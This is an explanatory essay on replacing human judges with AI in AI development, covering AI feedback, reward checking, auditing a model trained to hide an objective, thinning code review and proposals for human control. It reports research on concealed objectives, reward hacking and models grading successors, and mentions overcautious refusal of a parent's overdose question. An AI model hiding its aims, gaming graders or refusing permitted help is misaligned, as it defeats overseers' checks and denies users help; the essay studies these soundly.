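*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for producing much of its preference data without human judges. The developers write a list of principles in plain English, for example that the model should prefer the less harmful answer. The model answers a provocative question, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The improved model then writes two answers to each of many prompts. Another model receives both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and estimates the probability that each answer fits the principle better. These probabilities, such as 80% for answer A and 20% for answer B, go into the preference data. The developers train a reward model on this data and use its scores in reinforcement learning, as they would with human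 choices.

An AI model used sixteen principles to make about 183,000 comparisons of how harmful answers were. People still made the roughly 135,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of the model it started from. With human feedback the figure was 73%, and chance could explain the difference.

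AI feedback therefore replaces most human judging, but people still have to write the principles and notice when they produce bad results. For instance, a rule against harmful answers may teach a model to refuse a worried parent's question about an overdose. The judging model has also learned from human writing and usually from human preferences, so it can repeat human mistakes in every comparison.

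On some tasks, developers need no judge because a program can check the result. For a mathematics problem, it can give a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such rewards had raised one model's score on a competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71%. For open-ended requests, its finished model, R1, still learned from a reward model of human preferences.

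Developers still relied on human preferences and doctors' rubrics in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI could replace a rarer kind of judge, the experienced researcher. In its TASTE benchmark, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The models tested agreed between 41% and 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 comparisons, even the best model may have been doing little better than guessing.

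Researchers often disagreed with each other. Outside researchers agreed with the ratings only 53% of the time before the discussions and the removal of ratings that people weren't confident about, and 68% of the time afterwards. So for many pairs of proposals, there was no shared human judgement for an AI to learn. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so an AI that disagreed with the experts might have been right.

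### Searching for a planted fault

To test how well people detect a fault that a model conceals, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences and to avoid admitting this. The model also satisfied preferences that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of satisfying reward models' preferences as well as a set of habits.

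Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result makes sense, because the invented documents that explained the model's strange recipes were in the training data, which the fourth team could not see.

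Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. That is lower than the specialists' success rate of three teams out of four, but running the agents again costs less than hiring another team of specialists.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to other planted behaviours. An AI judge counts an investigation as successful only if the agent identifies the core of the behaviour. In one of the prompts, the agent is also told that there is definitely something to find. A real auditor doesn't know that, so false alarms matter too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an agent detects 42% of these but also wrongly reports a hidden objective in 10% of the others. It would raise about 8 correct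 alarms and 98 false ones. To estimate the false alarm rate, researchers also have to test agents on models with nothing planted in them.

AI does better when the signs of trouble are familiar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. An employer could reasonably let agents monitor training runs overnight and still want an engineer to review changes to inference code.

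### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told its developers to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

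The firm's number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while its number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The table shows how the firm coped.

| Share of changes | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 at the end. The number that received a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

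The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This supports the view that human review adds little, because suddenly losing protection against serious bugs should have led to more reversals. But it doesn't show that the code was equally good. He and colleagues had no data on outages or maintainability, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer reasons to reverse a change. Automated reviewers were also checking most changes by then, so the firm had largely replaced human review rather than stopped checking.

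Public AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

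Giving reviewers their own AI may not solve the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Those who used it still had difficulties with the higher review volume. Interviews suggested that people turned to AI review because they were already overloaded, so these difficulties are not evidence that the tools made matters worse.

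### Choosing the next experiment

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run, while AI has so far been shown to be good at repeating published ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models given the code and data behind a published paper could reproduce its results about 20% of the time in 2024, and had practically mastered the task fifteen months later. Skill at choosing useful experiments is harder to measure, because a well-chosen experiment can fail if implemented badly.

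In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated designing and interpreting experiments from running them. They wrote eight research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. For each problem, a "researcher", either a person or an AI model, described experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran all the experiments. Each researcher could use one high-end processor for 40 hours within a 120-hour period. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for that problem.

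The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. At that rate, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert the full 40. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months.

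The result covers only part of a researcher's job, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a quick, reliable score for each solution. When they withheld the score in a smaller test on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. This suggests that some of the models' strength depends on someone having defined success. It doesn't show that people would have done better without the score, because the fall could be due to chance and the experts had worked with the score.

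An AI model classified 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a truly new component. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the benchmark also offers little support for the idea that people supply the originality. People were better at recognizing when an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

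An expert who watched for lucky results might therefore improve on Opus 5.5's work. Nobody has tested this, because the experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

### Who decides what to build

AI companies still reserve the largest decisions for people. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that might take a skilled researcher a few days. People set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

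Paul Christiano, a pioneer of learning from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. The case for keeping people in charge starts with the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. If such a model also wrote the tests for its successor, graded it and approved it, the successor could inherit the same fault and pass every check. A human judge can be fooled too, as hurried evaluators were in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Avoiding this requires a check that the model being examined had no part in, by someone with enough time to do it properly.

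One can doubt the three-year forecast and still accept the argument about grading. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote to the Prime Minister about the underlying problem. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

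On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the agreement. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. The others are that developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is being used for good. The first aim describes a human on the loop. It would allow AI to carry out most of its own development, provided that people could really understand what was happening and stop it.

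OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on the same day, The Next Web reported. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, companies could get around the limits by gaming the measure.

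Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so that people stay in the loop. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, described the proposal in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The letter also discusses an assessment by METR, an independent research organization, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic removed confidential details from the report and declined to show them to the committee. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify, which is a problem for any agreement that depends on independent checks.

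### What human review costs

One argument against human review is that it delays the work. Suppose writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project still takes 28% of its original time (8% for writing and 20% for review). Even if writing were instant, the project would be only five times as fast. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into it. Delays can also deprive people outside the company of useful work. OpenAI argues that automated research could help to align AI and build defences against dangerous systems, so slowing all of it would slow safety research too.

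A company that slows down alone may let a competitor overtake it. Anthropic makes this point about pauses, and wants a system that would let companies in several countries verify that the others had slowed down too. At the software firm, many human reviews were approvals without comment. If those reviewers found nothing because they hardly looked, the reviews delayed the firm's work and gave it little protection.

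These are good reasons to stop asking a person to approve every routine change, especially where a mistake will soon show up and is easy to reverse. They are much weaker reasons to stop requiring human approval of a new model. A company makes few such decisions, and a wrong one may be hard to undo. Each follows weeks or months of work, so a few days of careful examination would add little to the total time. People would also still have to choose the aims, even with a better AI, because testing whether the AI had chosen well would require a standard that people supplied or accepted.

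People at the top depend on what others have checked. An executive who approves a model after AI has written the code, run the tests and summarized the results may know very little about it. One remedy is to read a random sample of the changes. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault, a team that examines 300 randomly chosen changes has about a 95% chance of coming across at least one. To recognize the fault, the team still needs engineers who understand the code well enough to have written it themselves.
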